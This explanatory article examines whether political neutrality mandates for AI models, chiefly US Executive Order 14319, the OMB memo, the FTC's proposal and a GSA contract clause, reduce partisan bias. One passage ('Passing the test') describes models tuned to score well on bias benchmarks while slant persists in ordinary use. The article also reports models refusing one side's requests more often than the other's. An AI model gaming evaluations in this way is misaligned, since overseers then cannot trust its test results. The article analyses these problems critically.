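# Whether requiring political neutrality in AI models reduces partisan bias in their outputs

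## What a neutrality requirement is and whom it binds

A political neutrality requirement is a demand that an AI model not favour one political side over another. Governments set such requirements for the companies that build models, companies set them for their own products, and users can set one by typing an instruction. Most of these requirements apply to large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and write answers to users' requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The best-known requirement is in a US executive order of July 2025, which allows federal agencies to buy only models that meet it.

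The usual aim of a neutrality requirement is to reduce partisan bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats opposing political sides. For example, a model might write a rousing speech for a tax rise and a weak one against it, or joke about one party's leader but refuse to joke about the other's. Whether a requirement can remove such differences depends partly on what caused them, and developers may not have introduced them deliberately.

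### Where slant can enter a model

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in text collected from websites, books, newspapers and forums. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the words that actually came next slightly more likely. Nobody has to pick a political position for this to work, but the model becomes more likely to produce views that are common in the text than views that are rare. Developers also choose which collections to include, which to filter out and which to count more heavily. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, argue that an LLM's "accuracy", strictly speaking, is only its match with the language in its training text, and that such text reflects only some of the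 ways people use language. If they are right, the training text does not give developers a neutral starting point.

A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it how to behave. Typically, people, or other models using written criteria, compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This process can introduce slant through the raters' preferences, the criteria, or spillover from one topic to another. For example, if raters prefer very cautious answers about ethnic groups, the model may also become cautious about immigration policy, which may affect one side's arguments more than the other's. Post-training also strongly influences which requests a model refuses, and refusing one side's requests more often than the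 other's is a form of bias even if every answer the model gives is fair.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer writes it, or a business that has built a product on the developer's model does. A single sentence in it can change how the model handles a whole class of political questions, and whoever writes the prompt can revise it in minutes without retraining the model.

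For a lawmaker, the important difference between these routes is intent. A line in a system prompt is always deliberate, and anyone who obtains the prompt can read it. Slant from the training text may be unintended, and it is stored in the model's weights, where it can't be read directly. Researchers therefore usually find it by asking the model questions and comparing the answers.

### Mandates, policies and instructions

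People use "neutrality requirement" to mean a legal mandate, a company policy or an instruction to the model. A government imposes a legal mandate on companies or public bodies, not on the model, and backs it with a penalty such as a lost contract or a lawsuit. A company policy is a developer's own decision that its models should treat political sides alike. It guides the staff who write post-training criteria and run tests, and the company can drop it at any time. An instruction to the model, such as "present the main views on contested political questions fairly", is written in a system prompt or typed into the chat. It binds nobody, and how closely the outputs follow it depends on the model's training.

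A mandate may lead a company to adopt a neutrality policy, which the company may carry out partly by instructing its model to be neutral. The effects of the mandate, the policy and the instruction each need separate evidence. If a researcher adds a neutral instruction to a model and its slant falls, that shows the instruction works on that model under that test. It does not show whether a law would have led the developer to add the instruction, because the developer chooses how to comply and may have several ways to do so.

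### Executive Order 14319

The mandate at the centre of the American debate is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. As a presidential directive to the executive branch, it binds the heads of federal agencies, who may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The order's truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Its one example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally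 encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless a user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

The word "intentionally" in that last sentence excludes slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone wanting it. The preceding demand for neutral tools has no such explicit limit, although "manipulate" also suggests a purpose. The exception allows a model to write a partisan speech when a user asks for one, since the user prompted the judgment. It also allows a developer to build in a political judgment of its own if users can readily see it. Elsewhere in the order, Trump instructs officials to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's demand for openness by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, its evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid requiring disclosure of the weights where practicable.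 A model with a declared lean might therefore comply with this part of the order, though it would fit awkwardly with the words "neutral, nonpartisan".

The three examples of harm in the White House text also involve no party, candidate or election. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. In the third, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the examples concern images, although the order defines an LLM by its "natural-language responses". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had described the order as aimed mainly at DEI. A developer could plausibly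 satisfy the officials who wrote the order by changing how a model handles race and gender, without changing how it handles taxes or gun control.

Under the order, federal officials should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work when companies sell them to buyers outside the federal government. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. Companies take on duties under the order only through contracts with federal agencies, so a company that sells nothing to those agencies has none. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke it and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays for decommissioning the model.

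### The memo that turned the order into contract terms

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 120 days to write guidance. OMB director Russell Vought issued it on December 11, 2025, about three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI", leaving "ideological dogmas" without an example. Axios observed that the memo uses the word "woke" only in the title of the order, and that the rest reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts.

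Most of the memo concerns paperwork. Whenever an agency seeks to buy an LLM, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product;
- a model, system or data card, a document that often summarises the training process, known risks and test scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
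- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Nothing on that list requires a vendor to test for political bias. An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it, and Vought suggests that this may be the case for public-facing models. The optional requests bear much more directly on the sources of slant. An agency can ask what the developer did to affect the factual grounding of outputs, both before and after post-training began. It can ask for the system-level prompts, particularly those that govern answers when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask which outputs the vendor's filters block, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Finally, it can ask for the methods and results of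 the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example of a method is testing with paired prompts on political topics. The tester sends two matching requests, one from each political side, and compares the answers. The requests might be for an essay defending a policy and an essay attacking it.

The memo sets no bias score that a model must reach. It also doesn't name a test, set a margin within which paired answers must agree, or appoint anyone to measure bias. Each agency decides whether the vendor has sent enough information to establish compliance. This approach follows from the order, in which Trump told OMB to avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude. As a result, a model that treats the parties unequally could still be judged compliant if its vendor submitted a complete set of documents.

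Agencies should write the requirements into contracts as material to eligibility and payment, which helps justify terminating a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. A vendor that takes corrective action can expect to keep its contract. Agencies must also give staff a way to report offending outputs, so a single bad answer could start this process even though no test exists for the model as a whole.

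The contract terms apply to every new LLM purchase after the memo's date. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before using any option to extend them. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages their managers to follow the memo as far as they can. Agencies need not apply the memo to models obtained under a free, open-source licence, but should examine those models before using them. The memo also does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

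Agencies commonly get LLMs through resellers or as part of larger software products. In those cases, the information they can obtain depends on whether the original developer will cooperate. The vendor that signs the contract may have no control over post-training, which shapes much of a model's political behaviour.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The order and the memo do not cover chatbots that private individuals use at home. A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It stems from a different executive order, number 14365 of December 2025. In that order, Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws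 that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency had 90 days, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), but published the proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months after the deadline.

The FTC argues that because companies have marketed AI systems as giving the best output technically achievable, consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. It concludes that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers its system toward some other objective. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, repeats the agency's example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct perceived "historical injustices". Stanford Law School's *When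 (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) explains that the analysis would be the same whether a company steered its system for profit, for political influence or to obey a state law.

The theory does not cover all inaccurate or slanted output. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the agency also accepts that systems properly balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity, and that users may want inaccurate output, as in fiction. A company can also steer its model openly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the disclosure would have to be clear and prominent, and that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe finds little guidance on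 what would be. On this reasoning, a company that plainly advertised its chatbot as conservative or progressive would deceive nobody. Like the executive order, the proposal applies most strongly to hidden and deliberate slant.

The FTC's immediate target is state anti-discrimination rules, and it singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state revised in May 2026. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the revised act, AI companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, and the FTC fears that they will distort outputs to avoid that liability. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, wrote that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups might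 be breaking federal law.

Mike Masnick raises a constitutional and a factual objection to the proposal in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), a fiercely hostile commentary. The constitutional objection rests on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. That case concerned social media platforms, so applying it to a chatbot's answers takes a further step, but the passage Masnick quotes is broad. His factual objection is that the FTC merely asserts what consumers expect. Steptoe reports that the agency does have one figure, an AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. This is evidence that people rely on the answers, but it is weaker evidence of what they expect of a model's political aims, which is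 what the deception theory depends on.

For now the document has little force of its own. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and the courts would still have to accept the FTC's reading of Section 5. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the statement because the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC would not commit at the outset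 to issuing a final version or to a date for one, and none appears to have come out by October 2026.

### From a rule to less bias

Any of these rules can reduce partisan bias only if it gives a developer a reason to act and the developer responds by changing the model or its system prompt. That change then has to alter the answers people get, and the new answers have to treat the political sides more alike than the old ones did.

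A neutrality requirement can fail at each step between the rule and less biased answers. A developer can answer the American order with documents alone, since documents are most of what the memo demands. It can write a special system prompt for its government customers and leave the consumer chatbot as it was, so the public sees no difference. It can add an instruction that has little effect on a slant that comes from the training text. The answers can also change a great deal without becoming less biased. A model may begin to refuse political questions, lean the other way, or present a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible.

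An experiment in which researchers instruct or retrain a model can show that bias is reducible, and repeated measurements of released models can show whether bias has fallen. Neither is enough to show that a rule caused the fall, because developers had other reasons to adjust their models' politics after July 2025, including customer complaints, bad publicity and rivals' claims to be fairer, and they were already replacing their models every few months. Showing that the rule was responsible requires some evidence of what a developer would have done without it, such as a change that only government customers received, or a difference between companies that sell to federal agencies and companies that do not.

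## The argument that neutrality rules protect against partisan manipulation

The case for a neutrality rule begins with people's growing reliance on AI models for information. In Executive Order 14319, the White House argued that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn and get information, and that ideological biases built into a model can distort its answers. Its conclusion is narrow: the federal government should not buy such models. A broader argument holds that neutrality rules protect the public from partisan manipulation. It has five premises:

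1. Many people get political information from a small number of AI models.
2. If a model favours one political side, its answers can sway the people who read them.
3. Users can't see the slant in a single answer.
4. Competition between developers will not remove the slant.
5. A neutrality rule would remove it, or at least reduce it.

All five premises are empirical, and later sections review evidence on most of them. The section on studies of people covers whether slanted answers change opinions and whether readers notice the slant. The sections on developers' own tests and on released models include evidence relevant to what companies do under competition. Evidence on the fifth premise comes from experiments in which researchers instruct or train a model to be neutral, and from the comparison of models from before and after the American order.

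The argument also depends on a value judgment. Even if every premise is true, a neutrality rule is worth having only if hidden political influence is a harm that governments should act against and enforcing it does not introduce a worse slant than it removes.

### Reliance, influence and detection

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how methods for controlling AI models could serve censors, cites a survey of six countries, including the US and the UK. The share of respondents who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and looking for information was the most common use. The survey covers information of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people ask about politics and could be exposed to partisan manipulation that way.

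The premise also requires that people depend on few models, and the evidence for this is firmer. Ball and Hackemann describe a market dominated by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. If those companies train on much of the same text, their models may lean the same way and agree when a user checks one against another. Search engines may add to the effect. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that people click on fewer links when a search returns an AI-written summary. This gives them fewer chances to see a second view.

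The second premise requires that an ordinary chatbot's slant changes people's views on questions where they have not already made up their minds. Evidence that a model can persuade when instructed to does not establish this, because an ordinary chatbot's slant is milder and often unintended.

Partisan bias is hard to see in a single answer because it is a difference in how the model treats two sides, and a user normally sees how it treats only one. A person who asks for a speech in favour of rent control and gets a dull one can't tell whether a speech against it would have been better. Some bias, such as a refusal or an insulting description of one party, is visible without a comparison, but missing arguments and one-sided sources are much harder to spot.

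The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), an analysis by a legal policy institute, makes the same point against the executive order. It warns that companies trying to please the government could steer a model to give answers that sound objective but affirm a particular ideology. Users would find slant caused by government pressure no easier to detect than slant introduced by a developer. That difficulty is a reason to have someone else examine the models, and to choose the examiner carefully.

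### Whether competition would be enough

If customers don't notice slant, a developer loses no business by leaving it in place. Some customers may prefer it. The Brookings study reports that users tend to favour models that agree with them. It also describes chatbots from Gab and Truth Social, two conservative social media companies, as part of a new class of alternatives to mainstream models. Competition may therefore produce chatbots that suit each side but no neutral one.

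Whether that outcome counts as manipulation is debatable. A person who picks an openly conservative chatbot knows roughly what to expect, as the reader of a partisan newspaper does. Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model will ever be fully neutral, so they treat a variety of models as a safeguard in itself. The Brookings researchers fear that a market divided along party lines would polarise the public further. These positions differ on whether a rule should protect people's ability to choose a source or preserve a body of information that both sides share.

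Competition would work better if customers could compare models. Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation, writing in RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict*, points to Anthropic, which published its paired-prompt test so that rivals could run it too. He expects companies to compete to prove that they are even-handed. A fair developer could advertise its score, but that would not sway users who want a chatbot that agrees with them. Scores would probably matter more to employers, schools and public agencies, which serve people of all parties and have to answer their complaints.

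### Slant that nobody intended

The order's ban on intentional bias might still fail to reduce slant, because it does not cover bias that arises by accident. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* (2025) that values emerging from training text may be inescapable. The Brookings researchers find the left lean of mainstream chatbots unsurprising, given how much training text comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. If most of the slant comes from such text, a developer could fully obey the ban and its model could still favour one side.

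The ban could even discourage developers from correcting a slant that comes from the training text. To correct it, a developer has to decide where the fair midpoint lies and train the model toward it, which is a deliberate political judgment. Under a strict reading of the order, a developer is therefore safer leaving an accidental slant alone than trying to correct it. The order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, so the developer could avoid this problem by publishing the criteria it used for the correction.

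The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has moved closer to a rule about effects. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare its drafts of a contract clause for LLMs. In March 2026 the agency proposed that contractors "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles. In June it dropped the words about commercial efforts, so contractors would have to ensure compliance. The June draft also lists ways ideological content might enter a model, including the selection of training data. Under such a clause, a contractor could less easily excuse a slanted model by saying that nobody had planned the slant, although the draft keeps the order's wording about manipulation.

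GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a deviation from its acquisition regulations, which allowed it to act before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and that the agency had made some of the changes industry groups wanted.

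The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that firms which use or integrate another company's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. It said they lack the technical access to change the model and the bargaining power to make the developer do so. According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), Pentagon guidance dated October 20, 2026 repeats OMB's caveat about resellers but describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplies template contract language. A rule that makes a reseller responsible for slant can reduce it only if the reseller can influence the developer or switch models.

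### Passing the test

A rule about effects requires a test, and a developer whose contracts depend on that test has a reason to train for it. If the test consists of paired essays for and against 150 policies, the developer can improve its score by teaching its model to give both essays the same length, structure and number of caveats. The model may still favour one party's explanation when a user asks why rents are rising in her city, because the developer never had to work on questions like that.

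In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy raises this problem with the scores that vendors submit to agencies. Hickok notes that companies can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks while problems persist in ordinary use. The Brookings researchers similarly doubt OpenAI's and Anthropic's political bias tests, because outsiders can't tell whether developers could game them or whether the two companies are measuring the same thing.

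Secret tests are harder to game because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. Under GSA's June draft, as Pullin and colleagues describe it, the government could run automated assessments at any time, without warning and with its own benchmarks. It would have to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited bias as the basis for action against the contractor. However, developers and the public couldn't check beforehand whether the questions are fair.

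### Government versions and public versions

The American order binds only companies that sell to the federal government, and some of their contracts have brought in almost no direct revenue. According to Hickok, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency, while OpenAI's contract cost $1. Companies have more to lose in future sales. The Brennan Center points to agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon made in July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) calls the government tech's biggest buyer and predicts that companies will weigh its wishes when making decisions about content.

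Even a strong incentive to satisfy federal buyers protects the public only if the public gets the same model. In discussing national censorship laws, Ball and Hackemann argue that training separately for each market is costly and complex, so developers may apply the strictest government's rules to everyone. The Brennan Center expects the American order to have the same effect. In its example, a student researching climate change with ChatGPT would probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets at work.

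Rozenshtein thinks it feasible, though not trivial, for a developer to fine-tune one base model differently for different customers. How far a change spreads depends on the method, since filtering the training text would affect every product built on the model, while an instruction for government users would affect only them. Hickok notes that the public cannot see what "government versions" companies may have supplied, so outsiders who test a consumer chatbot may learn little about the model that federal staff use.

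### Who decides what is neutral

The main objection to neutrality rules is that whoever enforces neutrality also defines it. Ball and Hackemann make the general point that the same techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions. An official who can declare a model biased can use that power against any answer they dislike.

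The Brennan Center applies this to the executive order, arguing that the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" is vague enough for agency leaders to press companies to suppress information about intelligence leaks, security lapses or conflicts of interest. It also says a developer might comply by blocking questions about diversity programmes or climate change, training the model on articles that deny climate science, or instructing it to treat the president's executive orders as authoritative. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a Brookings commentary on the same policy, objects that developers must guess what the president would consider "woke". This uncertainty can affect a model without any instruction from an official, because a company that doesn't know what is banned has good reason to avoid anything that might be. Small companies can least afford to settle the question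 in court.

Uneven enforcement could also leave the public worse off than having no rule would. If one popular model leans left and another leans right, and the government acts only against the first, users overall will see more right-leaning answers without seeing more neutral ones. Hickok writes that her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, and that the administration kept expanding its use. The section on cases covers this and other instances of official pressure.

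Rozenshtein accepts that complete neutrality is impossible, but he thinks a weaker version is workable. A weakly neutral model does not take firm, unsolicited positions on contested social and political issues, at least without making clear that it is doing so. This standard gives officials less discretion than a ban on "ideological dogmas". But someone must still decide which issues are contested, and an administration that rejects climate science could include the causes of global warming. Rozenshtein warns that the order's good qualities depend on the government abiding by it and not using it against companies it considers too left-wing.

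Publishing the test in advance would remove much of an official's discretion. If an agency must announce its questions, scoring criteria and pass mark before it judges a model, it can't invent a violation after seeing an answer it dislikes, and outsiders can repeat the test. But the choice of questions remains political, as the order's focus on race and gender suggests. Publication also makes the test easier to train for, a problem that GSA's secret benchmarks would avoid. An agency could publish the criteria and all past questions while withholding the next set, but until that set was released, vendors would have to trust that it was fair.

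Disclosure rules go further because they can work without officials judging whether a model is neutral. Rozenshtein considers the order's disclosure option easy to satisfy, since Anthropic and xAI already post their system prompts online, and he thinks the public would benefit if other developers did the same. A government that only collects documents has little opportunity to impose its views, but disclosure also does little to reduce slant. A system prompt shows the developer's instructions but not what the model learned from its training text, and vendors can write documents that reveal almost nothing. Hickok notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Officials also still have some discretion, because Vought left each agency to judge whether the documents are sufficient.

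With independent graders, officials who have an interest in the result would not be the ones measuring bias. Hickok wants independent evaluation of the models that agencies buy, and notes that OMB required it in an earlier memo on AI purchasing but did not mention it in the one on neutrality. Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their training methods and data to independent auditors, if not to the public. They also want tests that outsiders can run without a developer's help, in case the developer or the state is the source of the slant. Independence depends on who appoints and pays the graders. A panel that an agency can dismiss offers little protection, and even a secure panel can't force the agency to act on a bad grade for a company it favours.

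### The government as buyer and as regulator

In the United States, the capture objection is also a legal one. The First Amendment limits government control of private speech, but it leaves the government free to choose its own message. Rozenshtein thinks the Constitution probably protects an LLM's outputs, either as the developer's speech or because users have a right to receive them. If so, the order's legality depends on whether the government is acting as a customer specifying a product or as a regulator pressuring a speaker.

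Rozenshtein concludes that the government is acting as a customer and that the order is probably constitutional. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning services while refusing money to those that discussed abortion. In *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International*, by contrast, the Court held that the government could not make groups fighting HIV/AIDS adopt an anti-prostitution pledge in return for funding. The cases differ in whether the condition defined what the government was paying for or extended to the recipient's other speech. The Unbiased AI Principles apply only to the models that agencies buy, so Rozenshtein treats them like the condition in *Rust*.

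Rozenshtein thinks the best reply to his argument is that the government's specification changes what everybody reads if a developer can't practicably maintain separate models for the government and the public. He answered in August 2025 that the word "intentionally" limits the order mainly to fine-tuning, where separate versions are feasible, and that a vendor can comply through simple disclosure. GSA's June 2026 draft weakens the second answer because contractors would have to ensure compliance and submit to unannounced tests, so they could not satisfy the clause with documents alone.

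Rozenshtein's defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the order protects the public. The order is easiest to defend in court if companies build separate models for the government, but then it does nothing for people who use consumer chatbots. If companies sell everyone the same model, the order might reduce the slant the public sees, but the claim of coercion becomes stronger.

A law requiring all chatbots to be neutral would face a more direct obstacle in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the social media case that Masnick cites against the FTC's proposal. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court reasoned that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", though it sent the case back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis and did not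 strike down the law. If chatbots' answers count as the developer's expression, the same reasoning would apply with similar force to a state that wanted to correct the balance of views in them.

The Brennan Center worries less about the order's text than about how officials might use it. If a chatbot's answer offends the administration and spreads online, officials could threaten the company's contracts until it changes the model. The Center thinks this could violate the First Amendment because it would penalise a company for not favouring the government's views. Rozenshtein's analysis is compatible with that, since he notes that the Court has barred officials from punishing contractors for protected speech. They disagree about how reassuring the law is. The Brennan Center thinks the cost of a lawsuit and the administration's record of retaliation may be enough to make companies comply without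 a court ever ruling. The Brookings commentary calls the policy itself a violation of the First Amendment, but it does not address the government's greater freedom as a buyer.

A recent ruling on a different order gives the government's side some support. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused in October 2026 to block an order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The judge found that the challengers had not shown that the order likely violated free speech protections. The decision was preliminary and concerned contractors' conduct rather than their products' outputs.

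### Shared tests without an official verdict

Brannon proposes a middle course between a government standard and no standard, in which the government promotes common ways of measuring bias and leaves the conclusions to others. He agrees with the aim of the executive order but expects that a narrow reading of it would produce "compliance theater", with contractors working through ideological checklists. He says agencies should instead adopt shared evaluation tools like those developers have begun to publish. The Brookings researchers are more critical of the order but also want a shared standard that outside groups can use. They know of none that the industry has agreed on.

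This approach avoids much of the legal difficulty, because a government that publishes a test without attaching a penalty compels nobody to say anything. Agencies could begin under the current guidance, since Vought's memo does not govern their work on tests for general use. However, a developer with a poor score would lose only the customers who care about it. Politics would also still affect the design of the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is the obvious agency for this work, and the Brookings commentary reports that the administration's AI plan told it to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The public could check an official test against competing ones from universities, advocacy groups and companies.

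## What counts as neutral and how it is scored

Trump's order requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" but gives no method for recognising them, and Vought's memo leaves that judgment to each agency. Anyone who wants to measure neutrality therefore has to define it first. At least five definitions are in use, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

### Five definitions and one question

Suppose a user asks whether voters should have to show photo identification at the polls. In the United States, most Republican politicians favour strict identification laws to protect against fraud, while most Democratic politicians oppose them because they expect the laws to keep eligible people from voting.

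| Definition of neutrality | What a neutral model does with the question |
|---|---|
| No expressed opinion | It describes what the laws require and declines to say whether they are good. |
| Equal treatment of both sides | It will argue for or against the laws on request, and makes both cases equally strong and complete. |
| Midpoint between the parties | It recommends a compromise, such as an identification rule with free cards and a sworn statement for people who have none. |
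| Agreement with the public's average view | It supports an identification rule, because polls have long shown that most Americans do. |
| Fidelity to evidence | It explains that voter impersonation is very rare and that most studies find little effect on total turnout. |

A model that followed the polls would side with Republicans on the main question, so a tester who used the party midpoint would score it as right-leaning. The answer based on evidence happens to weaken one argument from each party, but on another question the evidence might weaken only one party's case. Equal treatment doesn't settle the user's question, because the user asked for only one answer. To score equal treatment, a tester needs a matching question on which the parties' positions are reversed, such as whether states should register voters automatically, and must check that the model is equally forthcoming on both.

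Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on an issue and recommend a policy. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study in which people evaluated AI answers, bases neutrality on whether approval of an answer is balanced. This approach relies on readers' ratings, which the next section covers, rather than on an assessment of the text itself.

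### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw largely on political philosophy to argue that no model can be fully neutral under any definition. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. Moderate views are political positions too, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, because testers would have to foresee every consequence of its neutrality or know what its developer intended, depending on how they judged it.

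Their other arguments are technical. They point out that training text and human raters can introduce slant, and that an LLM's word choice is partly random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, so a tester can't prove that a model is neutral, but can still show that it refuses one party's requests four times as often as the other's. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree. They also concede that certain limited forms of neutrality may be attainable for someone who already accepts values such as tolerance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Giving every opinion an equal chance would mean making room for apologies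 for Nazism, which could violate constitutions or human rights. The paper therefore recommends that developers document the political content of their training data, but does not ask them to balance it.

Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations of full neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a model's overall behaviour, and one to the entire AI market.

| Applies to | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
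|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer. | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's requests is itself a bias. |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering. | It can confuse users, and a bare fact may read as an endorsement. |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views. | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain credibility. |
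| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted. | A label doesn't stop the answer from influencing people. |
| One model | Uniform neutrality | The model responds alike to different users and to matching topics. | It can't tailor its answers, and the shared answer may still be slanted. |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics. | It may reinforce what users already believe. |
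| One model | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings. | Users may be swayed even when they know of the bias. |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete. | Users may not know which way each model leans. |

The two transparency options resemble the exception in Trump's order for judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user". Uniform and reflective neutrality are incompatible because uniform neutrality requires a model to give roughly the same answer to a question regardless of the user's details, while reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user's politics.

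Fisher and colleagues also examined which approximations of neutrality four models of the time used. They chose the response they thought appropriate for each type of question and counted how often the models gave it. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in 20.8% of answers. On questions drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time. The habit of giving both sides had apparently spread beyond questions of political opinion. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found 75% agreement.

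### Forced-choice tests

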